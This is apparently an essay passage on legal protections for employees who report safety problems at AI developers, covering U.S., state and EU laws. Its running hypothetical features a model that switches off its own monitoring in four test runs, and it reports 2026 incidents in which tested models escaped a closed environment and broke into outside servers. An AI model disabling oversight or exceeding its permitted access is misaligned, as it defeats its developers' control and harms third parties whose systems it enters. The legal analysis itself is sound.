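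An employee may also have to prove that the immunity applies. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset, because it could not yet tell what the documents contained or whether he would use them only to report a violation.

The SEC's rule applies to secrecy contracts as well as to what happens after a report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* forbids any action to impede someone from contacting the SEC, including a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that threatened them with discipline if they discussed the matter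 without approval from KBR's lawyers. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped. It has since settled many similar cases, which *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* uses to identify the contract terms the SEC objects to and the wording it prefers.

Bishop points out in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone. That matters because several AI developers have been private companies for most of their existence. The SEC used the rule against a private company in 2023, when it fined the energy business Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. But the rule protects only reports about securities, so Sam could use it if the company had told investors that its tests had found no problems, but not for a report about the model's behaviour alone.

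### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) goes further than the American rules in most respects. It sets minimum standards for the national laws that workers rely on. It covers contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, and some of its protections extend to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. A worker may go straight to the authorities, who must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and respond within three months, or six in justified cases.

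Under Article 21, people who report under the directive do not violate any restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. They can rely on this to have a lawsuit dismissed, including one for defamation or disclosing trade secrets. Under Article 24, no contract can waive these rights.

The directive sometimes also protects disclosure to the press. A worker can generally go public if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within the time limit. They can do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing. Suppose Sam works in Paris, the omission breaches a law the directive covers, and the company plans to release the model on Friday. He could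 argue that he had no time to wait for a regulator. But if a court later disagreed about the danger, he would have lost his protection and could not take back what he had said.

Article 21 also excuses Sam for acquiring the documents, unless he committed a self-standing criminal offence in doing so. Opening logs that he uses at work is probably safe. If he guessed a colleague's password to read her emails, national criminal law would still apply. The American trade secret immunity likewise does not authorise unlawful access to files.

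These rules help Nora much less. Article 21 might protect her from a lawsuit over handing in the logs, but ordinary law still governs liability for conduct that was unrelated to the reporting or unnecessary for revealing the breach. She didn't need to sign the false safety report to reveal it, so neither Article 21 nor the American rules protect her from liability for signing it.

### Reasonable belief

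Sam can be mistaken and still qualify for protection under each of these rules. California law requires him to have had reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation, and the directive requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope. If Sam thinks the law required the company to report the 4 runs and a court later reads the law differently, he may still be protected.

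Section 1102.5 protects an employee only if he believes there was a violation. LawAI points out that it does not protect someone who warns the government about a dangerous release that breaks no law. Illinois has a broader rule, which covers any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. In many states, judges also forbid dismissals that violate a clear public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court will apply this doctrine to a given case.

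An insider can reduce some of this doubt before reporting. The directive requires member states to provide free, independent advice. National law may also allow an authority to certify that a person qualifies for protection, which comes close to a promise made to that person. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline that refers callers to the appropriate agency, and the state's Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

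### Proving why the company dismissed someone

A dispute over Sam's dismissal would probably be about the company's motive, as with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Equal Rights Advocates, an American advocacy group, says California's Labor Commissioner used to be unable to pursue many retaliation claims because workers could not easily show the employer's motive.

Lawmakers have responded by making employers prove more. In California, Sam has to show that his report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him for legitimate, independent reasons even if he had never reported. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw.

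Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong tint so that the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this to the company's anonymous ethics line, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A trial court ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that its explanation was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to show this. An employer with a genuine complaint about someone's work can still be liable if it would have kept them on if they had not reported anything.

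California law also presumes in the employee's favour if the employer retaliates within 90 days of protected activity, and the employer has to rebut the presumption. If Sam reports on 1 March, the presumption applies to a dismissal on 20 May but not to one in July. Equal Rights Advocates describes the rule as covering reports of labour or equal pay violations. The statute's wording is broader and includes conduct protected by section 1102.5, though an employer might still contest this. Under the European directive, Sam would need to show only that he reported and then suffered a detriment, and the employer would have to justify its decision however much time had passed.

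Nora's employer could meet its burden more easily by pointing to the false report she signed. But that explanation would look much weaker if the company had known of the omission for months and her manager still had his job.

### Remedies that arrive late

PPG dismissed Lawson in 2017. The California Supreme Court did not decide which test applied to his claim until January 2022, and he still had to prove the claim after that. Few people can go that long without a salary, and an AI researcher who stops working on current models for several years may find it hard to return.

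Courts can sometimes act sooner. A California judge may order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the employer's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. The European directive also calls for interim relief. An order may get Sam his salary back, but his manager will probably still decide which meetings he attends and which models he tests.

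The size of the remedy matters as well. California allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which has gone to the employee since the 2023 reform. That is about half of one per cent of the equity Kokotajlo expected to lose. An employee may also recover lost pay and other damages, and the court can order the employer to pay the legal fees. Retaliation is also a misdemeanour, but the maximum fine for a corporation is $5,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

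An example with invented numbers illustrates the remaining risk. Suppose that the company is certain to dismiss Sam, that this costs him 100 in pay and equity, and that he has a 60% chance of eventually recovering 90. His expected loss falls from 100 to 46. In the earlier inequality, a bystander reports if his personal loss is smaller than the moral value he places on reporting. The law has therefore roughly halved the loss that this value must exceed, before counting the delay and strain of a lawsuit.

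### OpenAI's exit agreements

LawAI notes that a confidentiality agreement can deter a whistleblower even when a court might refuse to uphold it. Employees seldom refuse to sign these agreements when they are starting a job or when their employer is threatening to withhold their equity.

Kelsey Piper's Vox article on OpenAI's exit terms appeared on 17 May 2024. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the company gave departing staff seven days to sign. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the provision for cancelling equity should never have been in the company's documents and that he had not known about it (his post is reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Within days, Vox obtained company papers containing the equity terms. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior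 executives had signed them. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause.

OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual. Vox had also reported that the company could exclude former staff from its occasional events for selling their shares. Shares in a private company are otherwise hard to sell, so threatening to exclude people from these events could be almost as effective as threatening to cancel their shares. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI had promised to treat current and former employees alike in these sales.

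The terms also led to a complaint to the SEC. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. According to the Washington Post, the letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained a copy, wrote to OpenAI that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures". OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced a case over the agreements.

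Rule 21F-17 had been in force since 2011. If the allegations were accurate, OpenAI could not lawfully have used those terms to stop anyone from going to the SEC, but a departing employee with a week to sign might not have known that. Publicity led OpenAI to change the exit terms within days, long before any regulator could have completed an investigation.

OpenAI wasn't the only company to use such clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of the company's past agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns.

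### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy forbids retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline, and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic made narrower but more specific commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures its models required. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of that policy to the officer responsible for it, and the company promised to create a way to take reports about that officer to the board. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

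Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, and Meta's code both forbid retaliation, but they deal with legal and ethical breaches in general, not dangerous models specifically. American law requires listed companies, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to provide a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns about accounting and auditing, so a tester worried about a model would need another channel. A British statute also protects DeepMind's London employees when they report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law.

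xAI devoted a single sentence to the subject in its risk management framework of August 2025. The sentence stated that employees have whistleblower protections that let them raise concerns with government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". On a strict reading, this would not cover a false report about a model that is still months from release.

The companies can revise these texts, so an insider in late 2026 would need to check the current versions. Under the 2024 and 2025 wording, Sam could have reported anonymously at OpenAI, and at Anthropic if the omission breached its scaling policy. That wording would have done little for Nora, and none of the five companies appears to have promised leniency to employees who report breaches they took part in.

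### Holding a company to its promise

Whether Sam could sue over a broken promise depends largely on where the company made it. A clause in his signed employment contract or equity agreement binds the company like any other contract term. A policy on a website is less reliable, especially if the staff handbook says that company policies create no contractual rights. A court may still enforce a promise that an employee reasonably relied on, but Sam would have to persuade the court after losing his job.

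A company can also withdraw a policy. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised its managers continued employment unless its business changed substantially. It ended the policy in 1992, and some of the managers sued. The California Supreme Court sided with the company in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), holding that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits. Under that rule, an AI developer could probably cancel a general promise to whistleblowers before Sam had used it. Sam would be safer with a written term that the company could not change without his consent and that covered his right to sell his equity as well as to keep it.

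The company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor, however it is worded, because Nora's false statement is an offence against the state and the company has no authority to forgive it. If the company promised to hide her part from investigators and kept that promise, both it and Nora could be charged with obstruction.

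## What AI laws offer to employees who report

Most of the general rules protect an insider only if someone has broken the law, which leaves out much of what worries AI employees. Legislators have begun to write rules specifically for AI developers, and these help a bystander such as Sam more than the older laws do. As of December 2026, however, none of the new rules excuses an offence the reporter committed, so Nora gains little.

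### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers, which must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

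In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Companies have since trained much stronger models, so the list is probably longer now.

Employees can report under SB 53 in two ways, and far more people can use the second.

| | Reporting a catastrophic risk | Reporting a violation of SB 53 |
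|---|---|---|
| Who may report | A "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee, under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code |
| Must the company have broken the law? | No | Yes, or the employee must have reasonable cause to think so |
| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
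| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Remedy for retaliation | A lawsuit, temporary court orders and legal fees | Much the same, under the general Labor Code |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

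Sam tests models for dangerous behaviour, so he is probably a covered employee. He could argue that a model which switches off its own monitoring might evade its developer's control. But he would also need reasonable cause to believe that this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, and four runs in a test environment don't give him reasonable cause on their own.

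Sam has an easier case if the company misdescribed the tests. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company's published summary hides the 4 runs, Sam can report a violation, and so could a colleague in sales. Since large developers must describe their risk assessments, a company that conceals a serious danger will often violate the law. The restrictions on reporting catastrophic risks therefore matter most when a company has been honest about a danger and gone ahead anyway.

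An insider who reports a danger that breaks no law must also choose the right recipient. California's Office of Emergency Services isn't on SB 53's list of recipients to whom employees can report with protection, even though companies send their incident reports there. A covered employee who wrote only to that office about such a danger might have no protection under SB 53.

### The anonymous channel and the penalties

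Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. That exception would not necessarily keep the report from Nora's manager, who is probably not an officer or director. The statute also doesn't specify who should run the reporting channel.

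Employees can also use the channel to make some reports that the law doesn't protect. A covered employee may use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation covers them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose Priya, the other tester, sincerely reports a rumour about the missing runs, and the company works out who wrote the report and dismisses her. If a court decides that the rumour didn't give her reasonable cause, she has no retaliation claim under SB 53, even though she used the channel properly.

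Priya would benefit from knowing in advance whether the company considers her a covered employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a duty to notify all employees, with written notice every year. But the statute requires notice only to covered employees, and the company can either display it at work or send it to each of them annually. Priya could learn how her employer classifies her from an individual notice, but not from a workplace poster.

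The Attorney General can seek SB 53's best-known penalty, up to $1 million per violation, from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety plan. That penalty does not cover retaliation, for which the Labor Code's civil penalty remains at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that such a fine won't deter these companies, although an employee's own lawsuit might.

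The penalties in SB 53 fall on the company, so the law would not itself punish Nora for signing a false report, but other laws might, and SB 53 doesn't protect her from them. The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the federal government or to other state agencies. The office must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but the statute doesn't mention the risk of incriminating the employee who wrote the report. This matters because the covered employees are responsible for managing safety risks and are also the most likely to have signed something false about them.

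The public records law does not apply to these reports, so a journalist can't use it to obtain Nora's account. From 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an annual report with anonymised information about employees' reports. Lawyers will then have some record to consult, although figures on reports received won't show what happened to the employees who made them.

### Who dropped out of the bill

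Before passing SB 53, the California Legislature removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a legislative analysis. Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap because AI companies often hire them to attack a model in search of weaknesses or to evaluate its safety. If Sam did the same tests under a contractor's agreement, he would have to persuade a court that he was really an employee to be protected.

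Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition of a covered employee as unprecedented and very narrow, but its exact scope is uncertain. According to the Institute for Law & AI, critical safety incidents include thefts of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) that cause a loss of property. The definition could therefore cover anyone who works on information security, since they are responsible for addressing the risk of such thefts, or it might cover only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but until then insiders have to guess whether they are covered before they report.

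The Institute also objects to the thresholds. A risk of 49 deaths doesn't qualify, and neither does a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out may not qualify, however much damage it does. Because the harm AI might do is hard to estimate, the Institute expects some employees to keep quiet because they can't tell whether a risk meets the threshold.

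There is a case for a narrow scope. The Institute accepts that the people responsible for safety incidents are usually best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. An official who can't rerun the tests depends heavily on the judgement of the person reporting. A narrow scope also means that fewer people may send confidential details of dangerous capabilities outside the company, though the law allows them to send those details only to officials.

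Protecting only covered employees works only if other employees can safely tell them what they have seen. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team notices a dangerous but lawful capability and tells Sam, a covered colleague. SB 53 would protect Sam if he passed on the warning and had reasonable cause to believe it. The engineer isn't a covered employee and hasn't reported a violation, so neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects the engineer for telling Sam. The legislature could have protected anyone who warns a covered colleague and still kept the benefit of expert reports.

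Even a protected report may achieve little. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, according to the Institute, and no federal authority has established that it is responsible for such risks.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, S.1792, would cover many more people. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced it on 15 May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that Congress has often written whistleblower laws for a single industry, such as nuclear energy in 1978.

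The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), applies to current and former employees and independent contractors. Their employer doesn't have to be a frontier developer, or even an AI company. They could report three things:

- a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
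- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The third item covers dangers even when no law has been broken, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Sam could use it for the 4 runs without arguing that more than 50 people might die. He could go to a regulator, the US Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, his supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. He would need only a reasonable belief that what he reported met one of the definitions. The bill does not protect reports to the press.

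If the company punished him, Sam would complain to the Department of Labor, and he could go to federal court if the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days. If he won, he would get his job back, twice his lost pay with interest, and damages that include his legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force him to take the dispute to a private arbitrator first. These protections would have helped the people who had to accept OpenAI's exit terms or lose their equity, but only if they wanted to speak to the government rather than the public.

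The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. It would stop the company from dismissing Nora for going to the regulator, but it gives her no leniency or immunity for the false report she signed. The word "lawful" could also exclude Sam from protection if he took documents he had no right to see. He would probably still need the trade secret immunity in the separate federal statute to hand over the logs safely.

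The bill doesn't offer a reward either. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions the False Claims Act as another possibility for insiders who want a reward, but a claim under that act requires a fraud that cost the government money.

### What the bill's supporters would change

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group, published proposed amendments on 15 July 2026. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but think it leaves out some of the best-placed witnesses.

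Their clearest example is the outside evaluator. Suppose an independent institute tests the model for Nora's company without pay, and one of its researchers notices that the company's report omits 4 runs. She works for the institute, not the company, so the bill might not protect her if the company pressed the institute to dismiss her. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also forbid retaliation by any organisation whose contract gives it influence over the researcher's work.

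Earlier whistleblower laws had the same weakness. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud against shareholders. By 2010, the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress then extended the act to subsidiaries.

Gitau and colleagues would also delete the words about a company's failure to respond appropriately. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and the law that protects federal employees has no such requirement. They fear that an insider would have to prove both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response at all.

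The first fear seems a little exaggerated, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. The words also have a purpose, since AI developers handle dangerous capabilities all the time and Congress might not want to protect a complaint to a regulator about a danger that the company is already dealing with properly. But Sam may have no way to find out what the company is doing about the 4 runs. If his manager has ordered a second set of tests without telling him, a lawyer could argue that his belief was unreasonable. Deleting the words would spare him from judging decisions he can't see.

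The remedy is also uncertain because AI companies pay partly in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that salary, with half of it in equity, who lost a year's work would get about $557,000 in double back pay if a court counted only the cash, and about $1.1 million if it also counted the equity. The amendments would state that equity counts, which matters most to senior staff, who often have several years' pay in shares they don't yet own outright.

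They also propose to:

- protect reports that a company has violated a state law on AI, such as SB 53;
- protect people who help a colleague to report, or who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break the law;
- presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report, as California does;
- let courts protect an employee's position while the case continues;
- ban contract terms that discourage reporting, whether or not the company ever enforces them;
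- treat the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation, and let the employee stay and work while the complaint is pending;
- fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime.

The maximum fine for a company with $5 billion in revenue would be $50 million, 5,000 times California's civil penalty. The visa proposal addresses a harm that money can't repair, since an engineer on a visa who loses a job may also have to leave the country before a court hears the case.

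The amendments would also protect some disclosures to the public, though not of classified information. An insider could go to the press if official or internal channels had failed, if using them would probably be futile or lead to retaliation, or if the danger was imminent and serious. American law has no precedent for this protection, as Gitau and colleagues acknowledge, but the European directive has similar conditions.

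Protection for refusing an order would have helped Nora before she signed, because she could have told her manager no and had a claim against the company if it dismissed her. None of the amendments would help her with the offence she has already committed.

### September 2026 and the new Congress

The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill in the full Senate by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can stop, but Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

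This is weak evidence that many senators oppose the bill. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking unanimous consent requests in the last week before they left to campaign, on subjects as different as children's online safety and federal spending. Separate negotiations over a broader AI safety bill had also stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican leading those negotiations, as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

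Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The bill's sponsors come equally from the two parties, so the change may not hurt it. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by then. Its supporters would then have to introduce it again, though they could easily include the July amendments when they did.

### The Trahan-Obernolte draft

A broader federal law, now proposed in the House, could change what employees may report under SB 53. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It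 would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

Trahan and Obernolte later split the draft into several bills. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan's office says the act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

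For an employee in California, the effect would depend on which parts of SB 53 the federal law displaced. The whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, while the duties to publish safety plans and avoid false statements are in a different code. A federal law that overrode only those duties might leave the ban on retaliation in place, but a company could no longer violate duties that didn't apply. If the federal law imposed similar duties, a California employee could still report violations of them under section 1102.5, which covers both federal and state law. A contractor would need the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, whose federal definition of a violation would then cover duties that now exist only in state law.

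The FRONTIER Act would also increase the number of outside evaluators, the group Gitau and colleagues worry about. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a new official who could license independent organisations to assess developers. Staff at these organisations would see a great deal, and would need protection from both the companies they assess and their own employers.

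By December the bill was changing again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws less strict than the bill itself. Under that version, California might keep SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not appear to create separate employee protections like California's, so an insider in New York would rely mainly on section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

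That general law is better than SB 53 in some ways. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. A worker who suffers retaliation can ask a court for reinstatement, lost pay and, in serious cases, punitive damages.

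Section 740 generally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. Sam could skip this step if he reasonably believed that a warning would lead his manager to destroy the logs, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Another exception applies when a supervisor knows of the problem and won't correct it, and the manager who wanted to omit the 4 runs already knows about them. Sam would still be wise to write down why he skipped the step, since the company could later dispute his reasons.

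In 2026 the New York attorney general also called for confidential reports about AI through her office's portal. Confidentiality is weaker than anonymity, because an official may know the reporter's name and only agree to keep it from others. It also does not include leniency. If Nora used the portal to describe her part in a false report, she would be confessing without protection to an office that can enforce the law.

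Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, but its general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law, so they need no special rule for AI. They can report to a supervisor or a government agency. A federal law aimed only at AI development would be less likely to displace this general Act than a protection written for frontier developers. Like New York's section 740, the Act doesn't excuse the employee's own offences.

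### Article 87 and the AI Office's channel

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the existing Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act and to the people who make them. Sam would therefore get the protections the directive already gives other workers in Europe, including the shift in the burden of proof and the limited right to go public.

Article 87 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, had opened its reporting channel in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. For about eight months, an insider could report a breach of the AI Act through an official channel without the protection of Article 87. A report that also concerned an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection, might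 have been protected anyway.

The channel accepts anonymous reports and lets the AI Office send questions to the reporter without learning their name. If the company later identifies Sam and punishes him, he still qualifies for the directive's protection, as long as he met its conditions when he reported. Reporting to an EU body counts the same as reporting to a national authority.

The directive's wide coverage of workers and its reasonable-grounds standard apply here too. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen, so Sam wouldn't have to wait for the release. But the report must concern an actual or potential breach of EU law, so a danger that the AI Act permits is not enough.

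The act's requirements for frontier models are fairly broad. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If Nora's company ignored the 4 runs in its risk assessment, Sam could probably point to a breach. An insider working on AI for recruitment or credit scoring may have less to report for now, because the EU has postponed many of the duties for such high-risk systems until December 2027.

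An employee's protection also depends on where she works. The AI Act applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe, so an engineer in San Francisco can tell the AI Office about a breach. But a Californian court would not enforce the European directive against her employer, and neither SB 53's list of recipients nor the American trade secret immunity mentions foreign authorities. Anonymity might be the only protection the European channel offers her.

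The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. Those fines don't apply to individual employees. If Nora worked in Paris, her legal risk would come from national criminal law, and the AI Office has no power to promise that a French prosecutor won't charge her.

### Comparing the offers

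In this table, a reward or immunity counts only if it comes from the AI law itself or from the general whistleblower law that applies to AI reports. An insider might still qualify for a reward under another law, such as an SEC reward if the company had misled investors.

| Offer, December 2026 | Protection from retaliation | Anonymity | Reward | Immunity from prosecution for the reporter's own offence |
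|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Covered employees for catastrophic risks; all employees for violations | Internal channel for covered employees at large developers | None | None |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not enacted | Employees and contractors, current and former, including for some lawful dangers | No channel | None | None |
| New York's section 740, in force; RAISE Act from January 2027 | Employees and many contractors, including for lawful dangers | The attorney general's call promises confidentiality | None | None |
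| Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, in force | Employees, including for lawful dangers | No channel for AI reports | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 87, in force since August 2026 | Workers in a broad sense, for breaches of the act | The AI Office accepts anonymous reports and can reply to them | None | None; the directive excuses only the disclosure and, with limits, obtaining the information |

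## Designing a leniency offer for insiders at AI developers

The main penalties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act apply to companies. But an employee of an AI developer can break older laws, some of which carry prison sentences, and the AI laws don't excuse those offences.

### The charges an employee could face

| Federal offence | How it might arise at an AI developer | What the prosecutor has to prove about the person |
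|---|---|---|
| False statement to an agency | Leaving a serious fact out of an incident report | Knew that the statement was false |
| Fraud | Telling investors that a failed test went well | Meant to deceive them |
| Obstruction | Altering logs that investigators may want | Meant to impede them |
| Computer misuse | Causing an agent to enter another company's servers | Meant the unauthorised access to happen |
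| Export-control violation | Helping a banned buyer to get restricted chips | Acted wilfully |
| Theft of trade secrets | Copying a model's weights for a rival | Meant to benefit someone other than the owner |

Logs seldom show what a person knew or intended, so an insider who confesses may supply the hardest part of the case against herself.

The computer-misuse charge now looks less remote for someone who tests models. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in a closed environment whose only outside link ran through another company's software. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that the models found a flaw in that software on 9 July, reached the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers two days later. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations,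 two of which hadn't noticed. Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents.

The companies describe these break-ins as testing accidents, and there is no public sign that any employee told an agent to attack anyone. That makes a hacking charge hard to bring, because under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, replies that only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to know what its models might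 do.

Kajunju's argument is stronger against a company than against a tester, who may know that agents sometimes escape but not intend the agent being tested to break into anything. Mondaq also cites a clause on recklessness, which might cover a company that switched off safeguards and left a network connection open. But that clause punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission and then recklessly cause damage, so a careless test alone wouldn't violate it.

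Public statements give an engineer's lawyer little basis for advice. In September, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who build models to commit crimes, while Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. The FBI had not announced any investigation by then. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) describes growing pressure for tougher rules, and Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* argues for prosecuting executives whose systems commit cyberattacks. A lawyer could tell a tester that a hacking charge is unlikely, but couldn't rule it out.

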